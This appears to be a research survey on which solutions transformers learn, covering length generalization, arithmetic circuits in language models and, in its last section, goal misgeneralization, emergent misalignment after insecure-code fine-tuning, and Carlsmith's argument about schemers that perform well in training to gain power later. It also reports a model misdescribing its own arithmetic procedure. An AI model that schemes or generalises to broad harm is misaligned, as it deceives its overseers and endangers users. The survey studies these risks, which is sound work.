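Zhou and colleagues based a criterion for length generalization on RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. One kind of instruction applies a function to each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Another compares pairs of positions and averages values from those that match, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

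Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but that are probably hard for it to learn. Programs can use only small whole numbers, and the only arithmetic they can do with positions is to compare them or move to a neighbouring one. Each line of a program needs at most one transformer layer.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and no shorter program fits the training data but fails on other inputs. To count from 2 to 5, for example, a program can read the two endpoints and the latest output, then add 1 until it reaches the second endpoint. The table gives the results for the seven tasks used to test the conjecture.

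| Task | Short program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect with at least 10 extra symbols |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
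| Copy a string with repeated symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Find the parity of a string | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

A stronger test changes a task so that its shortest program changes too. To add two numbers, a program has to pair the digits that share a place value and carry from right to left. Zhou and colleagues marked each digit's position with a letter and had the network write the answer in reverse. For 54 + 37, it writes the 1 before the 9, so each carry depends on a digit it has just written. Once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit.

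With the same position markers but the answer in normal order, the program is longer, and the networks failed on these long carries. They succeeded when training included more long carries, which makes it harder for a shorter but incomplete program to fit the training data. With a scratchpad that kept track of the parity so far, every network trained on strings of up to 40 bits found the parity of 50-bit strings.

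For finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues designed a scratchpad that looks natural to people but requires a more complex program than the original task. Networks that used it learned more slowly and generalised less well than networks that answered directly. This was the most informative change, because anyone who believed that scratchpads generally help would have predicted the opposite.

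Researchers can apply this criterion before training, but they have to write the program themselves. Failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and Zhou and colleagues think finding the shortest one is probably intractable. The conjecture also can't predict how far a network will generalise. Because it concerns tasks, it makes the same prediction for every seed, and that prediction is wrong for the one-stage sorting networks.

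### A formal version of the program criterion

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaces the vague requirement of a short program with the yes-or-no question of whether the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a related language whose programs count positions that satisfy a condition. If it can, the theory guarantees length generalization. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this guarantee assumes an idealised form of learning, in which transformers trained on longer and longer inputs converge to the same algorithm. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset may not behave this way.

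Experiments also support the formal criterion. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers in one test set generalised to longer inputs on the tasks that a version of C-RASP with positions could express, and failed to on the others. Transformers can in principle represent all of these tasks, so representability alone would not have predicted which ones would generalise. The criterion also accounts for the persistent errors in the flip-flop task.

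*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this framework the most predictive one known to its authors. It also reports that no general procedure can compute how long the training inputs must be for a C-RASP task. A positive prediction from the framework therefore doesn't establish whether a particular training set will work.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether short programs are easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, at least until it finds one worth strengthening. A short program may be only a small part of that mixture. The paper calls it plausible that a small enough transformer would sometimes find the program by chance.

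### Recovering programs from trained networks

The conjecture's success does not show that trained networks run these programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the programs directly. They rewrote each transformer as an equivalent program in a version of RASP, assuming its normalisation steps were approximately linear. This program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every route through the network. They then removed the parts that did not affect the output and replaced learned matrices with standard instructions where possible.

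A recovery counted as successful if the shortened program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where networks generalised to longer inputs, and on none of the other three. For formal languages, it succeeded on nine of the 14 where networks generalised to longer inputs, and on none of the other three.

Some programs became much shorter. The complete program for finding the most frequent symbol had 56 lines for a one-layer network and more than 16 million for a four-layer network. Both shrank to the same three lines, which count the symbols and return the most common. For brackets nested up to four deep, the shortest program spread attention evenly to count the brackets so far, then used these counts to determine which symbols could come next.

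These results connect program length to the algorithms inside networks, but they do not show how often training selects the short program, because Huang and colleagues kept only the best-generalizing network they found for each task. The method recovered no program for five languages with good length generalization, so either the networks contained no short program or the method missed it. The evidence is also limited because only six tasks lacked length generalization.

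The sorting program is relevant to the choice between one-stage and two-stage solutions. It uses a single attention step that favours the smallest numbers above the current one, then picks the strongest candidate. This resembles the one-stage solution that failed on longer lists in other networks. The same short program can therefore describe either an accurate or an unreliable implementation, depending on how sharply attention separates neighbouring numbers.

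### Sensitivity to single symbols

Another way to measure simplicity is to ask how often changing one input symbol changes the answer. Zhou and colleagues mention Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who have conjectured a bias towards simple functions in transformers, and low sensitivity is one possible form of that bias. The sensitivity of a function *f* at a string *x* is

$$s(f,x)=\#\{i: f(x)\neq f(x^{(i)})\},$$

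where *x*^(*i*) is *x* with its *i*th bit flipped. Averaging over strings gives a score for the whole function. Anyone who can state the candidate rules can calculate this score without training a network.

Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For strings of 101 bits, its average sensitivity is 101. The majority function, which outputs whether most bits are 1, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because a single flip changes the answer only when the count is nearly tied. These values are consistent with parity being difficult and finding the most frequent symbol being relatively easy.

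But the criterion gives the wrong answer for many of the bracket networks. Over all strings of 20 brackets, EQUAL-COUNT has an average sensitivity of about 7.0 and NESTED about 0.64. NESTED has the lower score because it is true much less often. The criterion therefore predicts NESTED for every network, but none of the one-layer networks learned it. A score that depends only on the function cannot explain why the outcome changes with depth.

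The choice of strings to average over also matters. For the 20-bit task, the average over all strings is 0.00004 for the rule that checks all 20 bits and 0.0009 for the rule that checks only 15. Over the training strings, which are all ones or nearly so, the order is reversed, with averages of 10.5 and 8. Only the average over all strings predicts the transformer's behaviour, and researchers would have to choose it before training for the criterion to make a real prediction.

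### The volume of near-optimal weights

The learning coefficient λ is lower when near-optimal weights fill a larger volume. It is easy to calculate for a model with two weights, *a* and *b*. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², the only optimum is *a* = *b* = 0, and the area with a loss below ε is πε. λ is the exponent of ε, which is 1 here. If the loss is *a*²*b*², every point with *a* = 0 or *b* = 0 is optimal, and λ = 1/2. With ε = 0.0001 and both weights between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below ε is about 700 times larger for the second loss than for the first.

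Levine states Watanabe's theorem for solutions that match the true distribution exactly. Applying the same leading terms to solutions with different average losses *L* gives each one an approximate free energy of

$$F=nL+\lambda\log n,$$

where *n* is the number of examples. Bayesian learning gives more probability to the solution with the lower free energy. Like description length, the formula lets a simpler solution win on a small dataset and a more accurate one win on a larger dataset.

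Suppose solution A has an average loss 0.001 higher than solution B, but its λ is lower by 5. The two free energies are equal when 0.001*n* = 5 log *n*, at about 54,500 examples. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives odds of about 60 to 1 for A. With 60,000, it gives odds of nearly 150 to 1 for B. These odds ignore smaller terms in the free energy, which could move the crossover.

For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a trained solution. They use gradient descent with added noise, adjusted so that each set of weights has a probability proportional to its prior probability times

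$$e^{-nL/\log n}.$$

The average total loss of these samples exceeds the minimum by about λ log *n*. If *n* is 22,000, log *n* is about 10, so an excess of 300 means that λ is about 30. Mathematicians can calculate λ directly for some small models, without training them, but for larger models researchers first need an example of each candidate solution.

Levine reports that estimates of λ jump during training when new internal structure forms. This makes λ useful for detecting changes, although the evidence comes mostly from fairly small networks and validation is preliminary. Detecting a change after it begins is easier than predicting which of two algorithms training will select.

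### An open problem for modular addition

Levine poses a problem that would connect λ to a known algorithm. A network with one hidden layer adds two numbers modulo an odd number *p*. Each hidden neuron adds one learned value for each input, squares the sum and contributes a vector to the output. With at least 2*p* − 1 neurons, the network can solve the task exactly using neurons that each respond to a single frequency. Levine asks whether all nearby exact solutions with the smallest local λ must also have this single-frequency form, apart from neurons that contribute nothing. The first useful case is *p* = 5 with nine neurons.

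A proof would show that, near such a solution, the geometrically simplest solutions are also ones people can understand, while a counterexample would show that the two kinds of simplicity can differ. Neither result would show which frequency a particular neuron learns. If *p* is prime, multiplying all the number labels by the same nonzero constant can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task, so a solution and its relabelled copy have the same λ and weight norm. He, Wang and colleagues found that the winning frequency depended on the random starting magnitudes and phases.

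The usual definition of λ also poses a problem for extending Watanabe's theorem to gradient descent. It requires a local minimum, but training in deep linear networks can pause near a saddle point, where some directions still lead downhill. As a first step, Levine proposes defining a suitable replacement, then testing whether it rises each time the network leaves a plateau and the loss falls.

Even if gradient descent did favour solutions with a low λ, these might not be the intended ones. Levine points out that the theory allows a shortcut to have a lower λ than the intended solution.

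### How the criteria perform across the known cases

Weight norm and early growth rate are more closely tied to training than the other measures. Varma and colleagues used weight norm to predict ungrokking, but they first had to train networks that contained mainly one circuit or the other. In grammar learning, total weight norm did not identify the best depth.

Researchers can use early growth rate to make predictions before training if they have equations for how each circuit develops. Nguyen and Reddy did this for the effect of context length. Early growth rate is less useful for predicting which solution lasts.

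In the table, "before" means researchers derived a prediction and then tested it, and "after" means the criterion explains a result they already had. "Against" marks a result that conflicts with the criterion, and "tie" means the candidates have equal scores. The ties and the sensitivity entries come from calculations using the definitions, not from separate experiments. A dash means none of the studies discussed gives a clear test. Nobody has compared all six criteria on the same set of networks.

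| Case | Description length | Program length | Sensitivity | Learning coefficient | Norm | Early growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or shape of digits | Before | – | – | – | – | – |
| EQUAL-COUNT or NESTED | – | – | Against | – | – | – |
| Frequency of a neuron in modular addition | – | – | – | Tie | Tie | After |
| Memorising or generalising in grokking | – | – | – | – | Before | Before, partly right |
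| Longer inputs in algorithmic tasks | – | Before | After | – | – | – |
| One-stage or two-stage sorting | – | Against | – | – | – | After |
| In-context or in-weights learning | – | – | – | – | After | Before |
| Training tasks or general method | Before, partly right | – | – | – | – | Before |
| Linear or hierarchical grammar | Before, partly right | – | – | – | Against | – |

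## Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Addition is a good test of whether results from small networks carry over to language models, because researchers know in detail how small networks add. Networks trained on modular addition use periodic features at several frequencies in parallel. For ordinary addition, *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer transformer handled each digit of the answer in its own parallel stream. Three research groups have proposed explanations of how pretrained language models add.

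### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which these models read as single tokens. The internal state for a number *a* is approximately

$$h(a)\approx C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big],$$

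where *C* is a fitted matrix and the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Each circle records the remainder after division by its period, so the model can add the two numbers separately on each one.

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum on that circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, and the circles with shorter periods help to separate them. All four periods divide 100, so the circles cannot distinguish 95 from 195, and the model needs other information about a number's size.

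Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the internal state for that number with the state for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while inserting a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09.

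Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Their evidence supports the claim that the model represents the sum as a helix, but it does not rule out a method closer to the Pizza algorithm. The helix also fit the sum less well in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional algorithms.

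The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Suppose a candidate's score is the sum, over the helix's four circles, of the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the correct answer. The correct answer scores 4, a candidate off by 10 scores 3.81, and one off by 1 scores only 1.12. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failed carries caused the answers that were 10 too low.

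### Narrow heuristics that vote

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the same kind of computation at the level of individual neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on all four arithmetic operations with numbers up to 300. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a table of memorised answers.

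Each heuristic responds to a simple pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the answer has a particular digit in a particular place. Many neurons contribute to the correct answer, and none determines it alone.

In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the problems that activated it most strongly fitted the heuristic's pattern.

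Removing all the neurons associated with one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% to an average of about 66% on problems where that heuristic applied, and lowered it less on other problems. This difference supports the claim that the neurons do what their labels suggest. The study also found a circuit that accounted for 96% of performance, but that result is weaker support because it doesn't show what the circuit's components compute.

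### Rough size and last digit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the feed-forward layers with a more interpretable approximation, then traces how features (internal units that respond to recognisable properties) contribute to a single answer.

For 36 + 59, the researchers found two main paths:

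1. **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table. It supports answers ending in 5.

The model combines the rough estimate with the last digit, 5, and answers 95. The estimate is off by 3, but 95 is still the closest number ending in 5. The model needs no explicit carry, because the estimate already determines the tens digit. An estimate below 90 would have favoured 85, which is off by 10, the most common kind of error in GPT-J.

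The researchers also tested the table feature in ordinary text. In a journal citation, it helped the model compute the year 1995 from the volume number and the journal's founding year. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998, as expected under this account. This is good evidence about that feature, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's addition the two paths explain.

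### Where the accounts agree and differ

The three accounts largely describe the same computation at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds to every fifth number a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave of period 5. The last-digit path corresponds to the circle of period 10, and the rough-size path corresponds to the line and the largest circle.

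Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the neurons to the helix more directly. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that the model uses for several kinds of addition. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for a different period. The model also uses them to find the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

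This is evidence for a reusable method rather than a collection of unrelated rules, at least for this part of the computation. However, the causal evidence is incomplete. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports steering the answer by enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

The heuristic account covers more operations than the helix account. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix preserved less of the relevant information than a general-purpose summary of the same state. The two studies also tested GPT-J under different conditions. The helix study used numbers below 100 and added an instruction to the prompt, and GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 without an instruction and analysed only the sums GPT-J answered correctly, which were 23% of the total. GPT-J also represents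 three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so the two studies may have observed partly different mechanisms.

The percentages from the two studies aren't comparable either, since one measures how well a formula can replace an internal state and the other measures how much accuracy depends on groups of neurons. The main unresolved question is how the feed-forward layers combine the two operands. A precise rotation and a set of overlapping lookup rules could produce similar periodic patterns.

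### What small networks predicted

As results from small networks suggested, language models do arithmetic with periodic features and several circuits in parallel. Those results did not indicate which periods language models would use. In small networks trained on modular addition, the frequency that becomes dominant in a neuron depends on its starting weights, but language models repeatedly develop periods of 2, 5 and 10. Llama even adds months in base 10 instead of using a period of 12.

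In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace these periods to the data. The frequencies of numbers in text already follow a pattern with the same three periods. The researchers trained 300-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to these frequencies, the periodic peaks remained.

However, the peaks don't show that a model can use the periods for arithmetic. An LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. The average embedding differed by last digit, but individual embeddings varied so much that the groups overlapped. The probe worked much better on the transformer. In the experiment with random replacements, the probe performed no better than guessing, so useful number features also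 depend on the contexts in which numbers appear.

The persistence of heuristics fits the small-network results less well, because in grokking a general circuit eventually replaces one that memorises answers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The final set of heuristics developed gradually, and at each checkpoint the neurons already in that set accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign of a competing mechanism.

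But Pythia-6.9B answered only 30% of these additions correctly even at the end of training. It had not fitted the task, as networks do before they grok, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen in a language model that had mastered addition. The study also did not examine the first 23,000 training steps.

Several differences in training could make heuristics last longer in language models. Addition contributes little to the total loss on ordinary text, so the remaining errors create little pressure to learn an exact method. Small networks are also trained on the same sums thousands of times under steady weight decay, whereas language models are trained on most passages once or a few times, although common sums recur. None of these studies varies these factors one at a time.

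A network can still learn the periodic solution when its task involves more than addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer that had to look up the values of variables before adding them. The transformer used the known periodic mechanism, and the relevant part of the network alone added 99.94% of the pairs correctly. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied the weights of an accurate addition network into a larger one, then trained it mostly on subtraction. The larger network used the copied circuits for both operations.

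Language models can also represent more exact arithmetic solutions than the ones ordinary training selects. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) wrote arithmetic circuits directly into two pretrained models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, without using training examples. The circuits' nonzero weights numbered at most 0.057% of the model's parameter count, and accuracy on six-digit problems was 99.17% and 100%. Fine-tuning small added weight matrices on 12,800 examples achieved only 42.2% and 61.7%.

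### How models split numbers into tokens

The method a model needs for arithmetic depends partly on how its tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that Qwen models and early Llama models read each digit separately, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A model that outputs a three-digit answer as one token must work out all its digits at once, but one that writes digits separately must choose the first before it has written the digits that determine the carry.

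*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) used probes to examine this difference. Gemma and Mistral both use single-digit tokens. When they wrote the hundreds digit of a sum, their internal states contained some information about the tens digit but very little about the units. Llama-3's states contained all three digits. The paper proposes that the single-digit models look only one place ahead.

This heuristic fails when a carry passes through two places. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 depends on the units. Two random tens digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, so a model could use the heuristic and still get most sums right.

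Splitting longer numbers from left to right creates another difficulty:

| Direction | Numbers to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| From the left | 987\|6 and 456\|7 | 144\|43 |
| From the right | 9\|876 and 4\|567 | 14\|443 |

Splitting numbers from the right lines up digits with the same place value. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding commas every three digits from the right improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%.

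The tokenizer also affects which representation training selects. Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch on addition alone. When answers were spread over several tokens, each token required a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations. When the whole answer was one token, several strategies were possible, and the representation depended on the optimizer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) presents a way to separate the effect of tokenizing the inputs from the effect of tokenizing the answer, by splitting the inputs, the answer, both or neither into digits.

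A language model can process digits separately even when it reads a number as a single token. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models, including Llama 3, solve arithmetic digit by digit, with separate circuits for different digit positions.

### Development and model size

The available evidence suggests that language models learn arithmetic gradually during pretraining. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) probed four layers of a small language model at different checkpoints. As training continued, the correct digit became easier to distinguish from other possible outputs. This agrees with the gradual growth of heuristics in Pythia.

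Larger models don't necessarily replace heuristics with an exact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues found similar mechanisms in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama3 models. Both models answered 97% of additions correctly, while accuracy on multiplication rose from 84% in the smaller model to 99% in the larger one. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Models with similar number representations could still use them differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

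### When a model writes out its steps

Written reasoning lets a model use its own output as a scratchpad. To add 36 and 59, it can write that 6 + 9 is 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Each step needs only a small sum, so the same lookup circuits might be enough to carry out an exact written procedure. In that case, writing would change the algorithm for the whole problem without changing how the model computes each step.

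A model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of the procedure it used. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had reached 95, it described the usual method with a carry, but their analysis had found the two parallel paths instead.

Even when a model writes the steps before the answer, it may still use the shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that models try to solve a problem directly while also following the written steps, and that the two routes converge in later layers. It also cites work that found neurons in Llama-2 holding partial results such as carries. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that the causal role of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty.

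Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tested whether writing out reasoning steps changes a model's internal state in a useful way. They took features from runs in which Pythia models reasoned step by step about school mathematics problems and inserted them into runs without reasoning. This made the correct answer more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one. The paper describes this as a clear scale threshold, but testing two sizes cannot show where a threshold lies or whether the change is gradual.

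*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that frontier models depend on large numbers of reasoning tokens for arithmetic. For these models, the procedure they write out may therefore matter more than the circuits that do arithmetic in a single forward pass.

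## Learned goals in frontier models

For arithmetic, researchers could compare language models with small networks whose algorithms they already knew. They have no such reference for a frontier model's goals, but as with algorithms, several goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere.

The analogy is imperfect because two different algorithms could serve the same goal. A goal here is a summary of what a system's behaviour tends to bring about across many situations. Competition between goals is therefore more like the choice between EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, which disagree on unfamiliar strings, than like the choice between the Clock and the Pizza, which give the same sums.

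### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward used in training. The standard example comes from reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that lead to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

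At least three goals fit the training levels, and it takes two tests to separate them.

| Goal | Coin at the end (training) | Coin elsewhere | End wall that lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Passes through the wall |

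The agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right". The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, so speaking of the agent's goal is a simplification even in this simple game.

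Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that separates a wrong goal from plain incompetence. For a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces, they compare

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions *R* the agent might be optimizing, and the second over fixed policies *d* that optimize nothing. Each η is a prior, the weight a candidate has in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second on average. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old position had negative log probabilities of 14.1 and 30, or odds of about 8 million to one that it was pursuing a goal. An agent that got stuck had 72 and 69, which favours a fixed policy.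 The researchers warn that a useful prior over goals is hard to define, and that the sums quickly become too large to compute in complex environments.

Changing the training data changed the goal the agents learned. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and the agent collected coins placed anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variation. They learned to go to the upper right corner, where the reward had always been, and kept relying on location until the rewards were spread over quite a large region.

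Agents can also strongly prefer one proxy over another when the training data doesn't distinguish between them. After learning to reach a yellow line, agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they went to the gem 89% of the time. The misgeneralization was consistent across random seeds, unlike the choice between bracket rules. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. In another game, agents needed one key to open each chest and earned rewards only for opening chests, but they learned to collect keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

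### Narrow and broad misalignment

For language models, the closest measured case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They took safety-trained models and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models, especially GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on nearly the same insecure code mostly did not either when the request presented it as material for a security course.

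At least two solutions fit this training data. A model could write insecure code when asked for code and otherwise stay the same, or it could become harmful in general. All the examples are coding requests, so the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles circuit efficiency in grokking, where the solution that needs smaller weights eventually wins. If the same pressure is at work here, it favours the broader solution in both cases, which is the one people want in grokking but the harmful one here. As in grokking, researchers have to train both solutions before they can rank them.

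Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a different path through training would lead to a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which restarted or cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. The largest such advantage was small once they used enough questions. In most of their experiments, models that fitted the narrow data better were more misaligned elsewhere.

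This suggests that the preference for the broad solution does not depend on fine details of the training path. The evidence is limited because the schedules were tried on one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

### Predicting where the misalignment appears

The broad solution is not equally broad for every question. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could predict much of the variation from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's internal state *h*(*x*) for each test prompt *x* and measured its distance from the average state $\bar h$ for the fine-tuning prompts:

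$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\bar h\big).$$

The test set had 822 prompts from real chatbot users, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. After fine-tuning, another language model scored how "evil" each answer was. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning data, the more evil its answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

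The −0.73 correlation probably overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. It comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. It also comes from the layer that gave the best result in each case, although the pattern held across many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a similar but weaker relationship. Using internal states recorded before fine-tuning, they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions.

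The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code. In a dataset of odd tastes, for example, the question "What kind of music do you like?" became a request for a function that returns a favourite type of music. Training on the code versions led to less misalignment than training on the conversational versions, with an average drop of 52.5%.

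Researchers disagree about whether different datasets lead to the same broad solution. Earlier work had found a shared misalignment direction, which separates misaligned answers from aligned ones in the model's internal states. Li, Dai and colleagues extracted such a direction from separate copies of one model, each fine-tuned on different data. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

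*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning, and interprets these directions as a persona. Removing them from the internal states throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

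The two results conflict less than they seem to. A set of several directions can contain two at right angles, so low similarity between single directions doesn't rule out a shared set. But Li, Dai and colleagues also found no link between distance and evil answers in models prompted to adopt an evil persona. If fine-tuning simply switched on such a persona, fine-tuned and prompted models should show the same pattern.

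The distance measure is closer to a prediction made before training than most of the evidence about goals is. But it ranks prompts by how far the misalignment will spread, and does not rank the narrow solution against the broad one.

### Counting the goals that fit

The debate about more capable models is mostly theoretical, and much of it concerns scheming. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current task.

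Carlsmith sets out a counting argument for expecting schemers. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its trainers intended, reward itself, or something closely correlated with either. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training is useful for all of them. Schemers therefore account for more of the possible goals, so training should select a schemer, other things equal.

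The result of the counting argument for scheming depends on what one counts. The great majority of individual goals a model could have would make it a schemer, but schemers are only one of four kinds of model (those that pursue the intended goal, a correlated goal, reward or, in the case of schemers, power). Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, in which there are many ways to end up with a schemer and the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training on varied, long tasks would produce a schemer, given a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than people and understands its situation.

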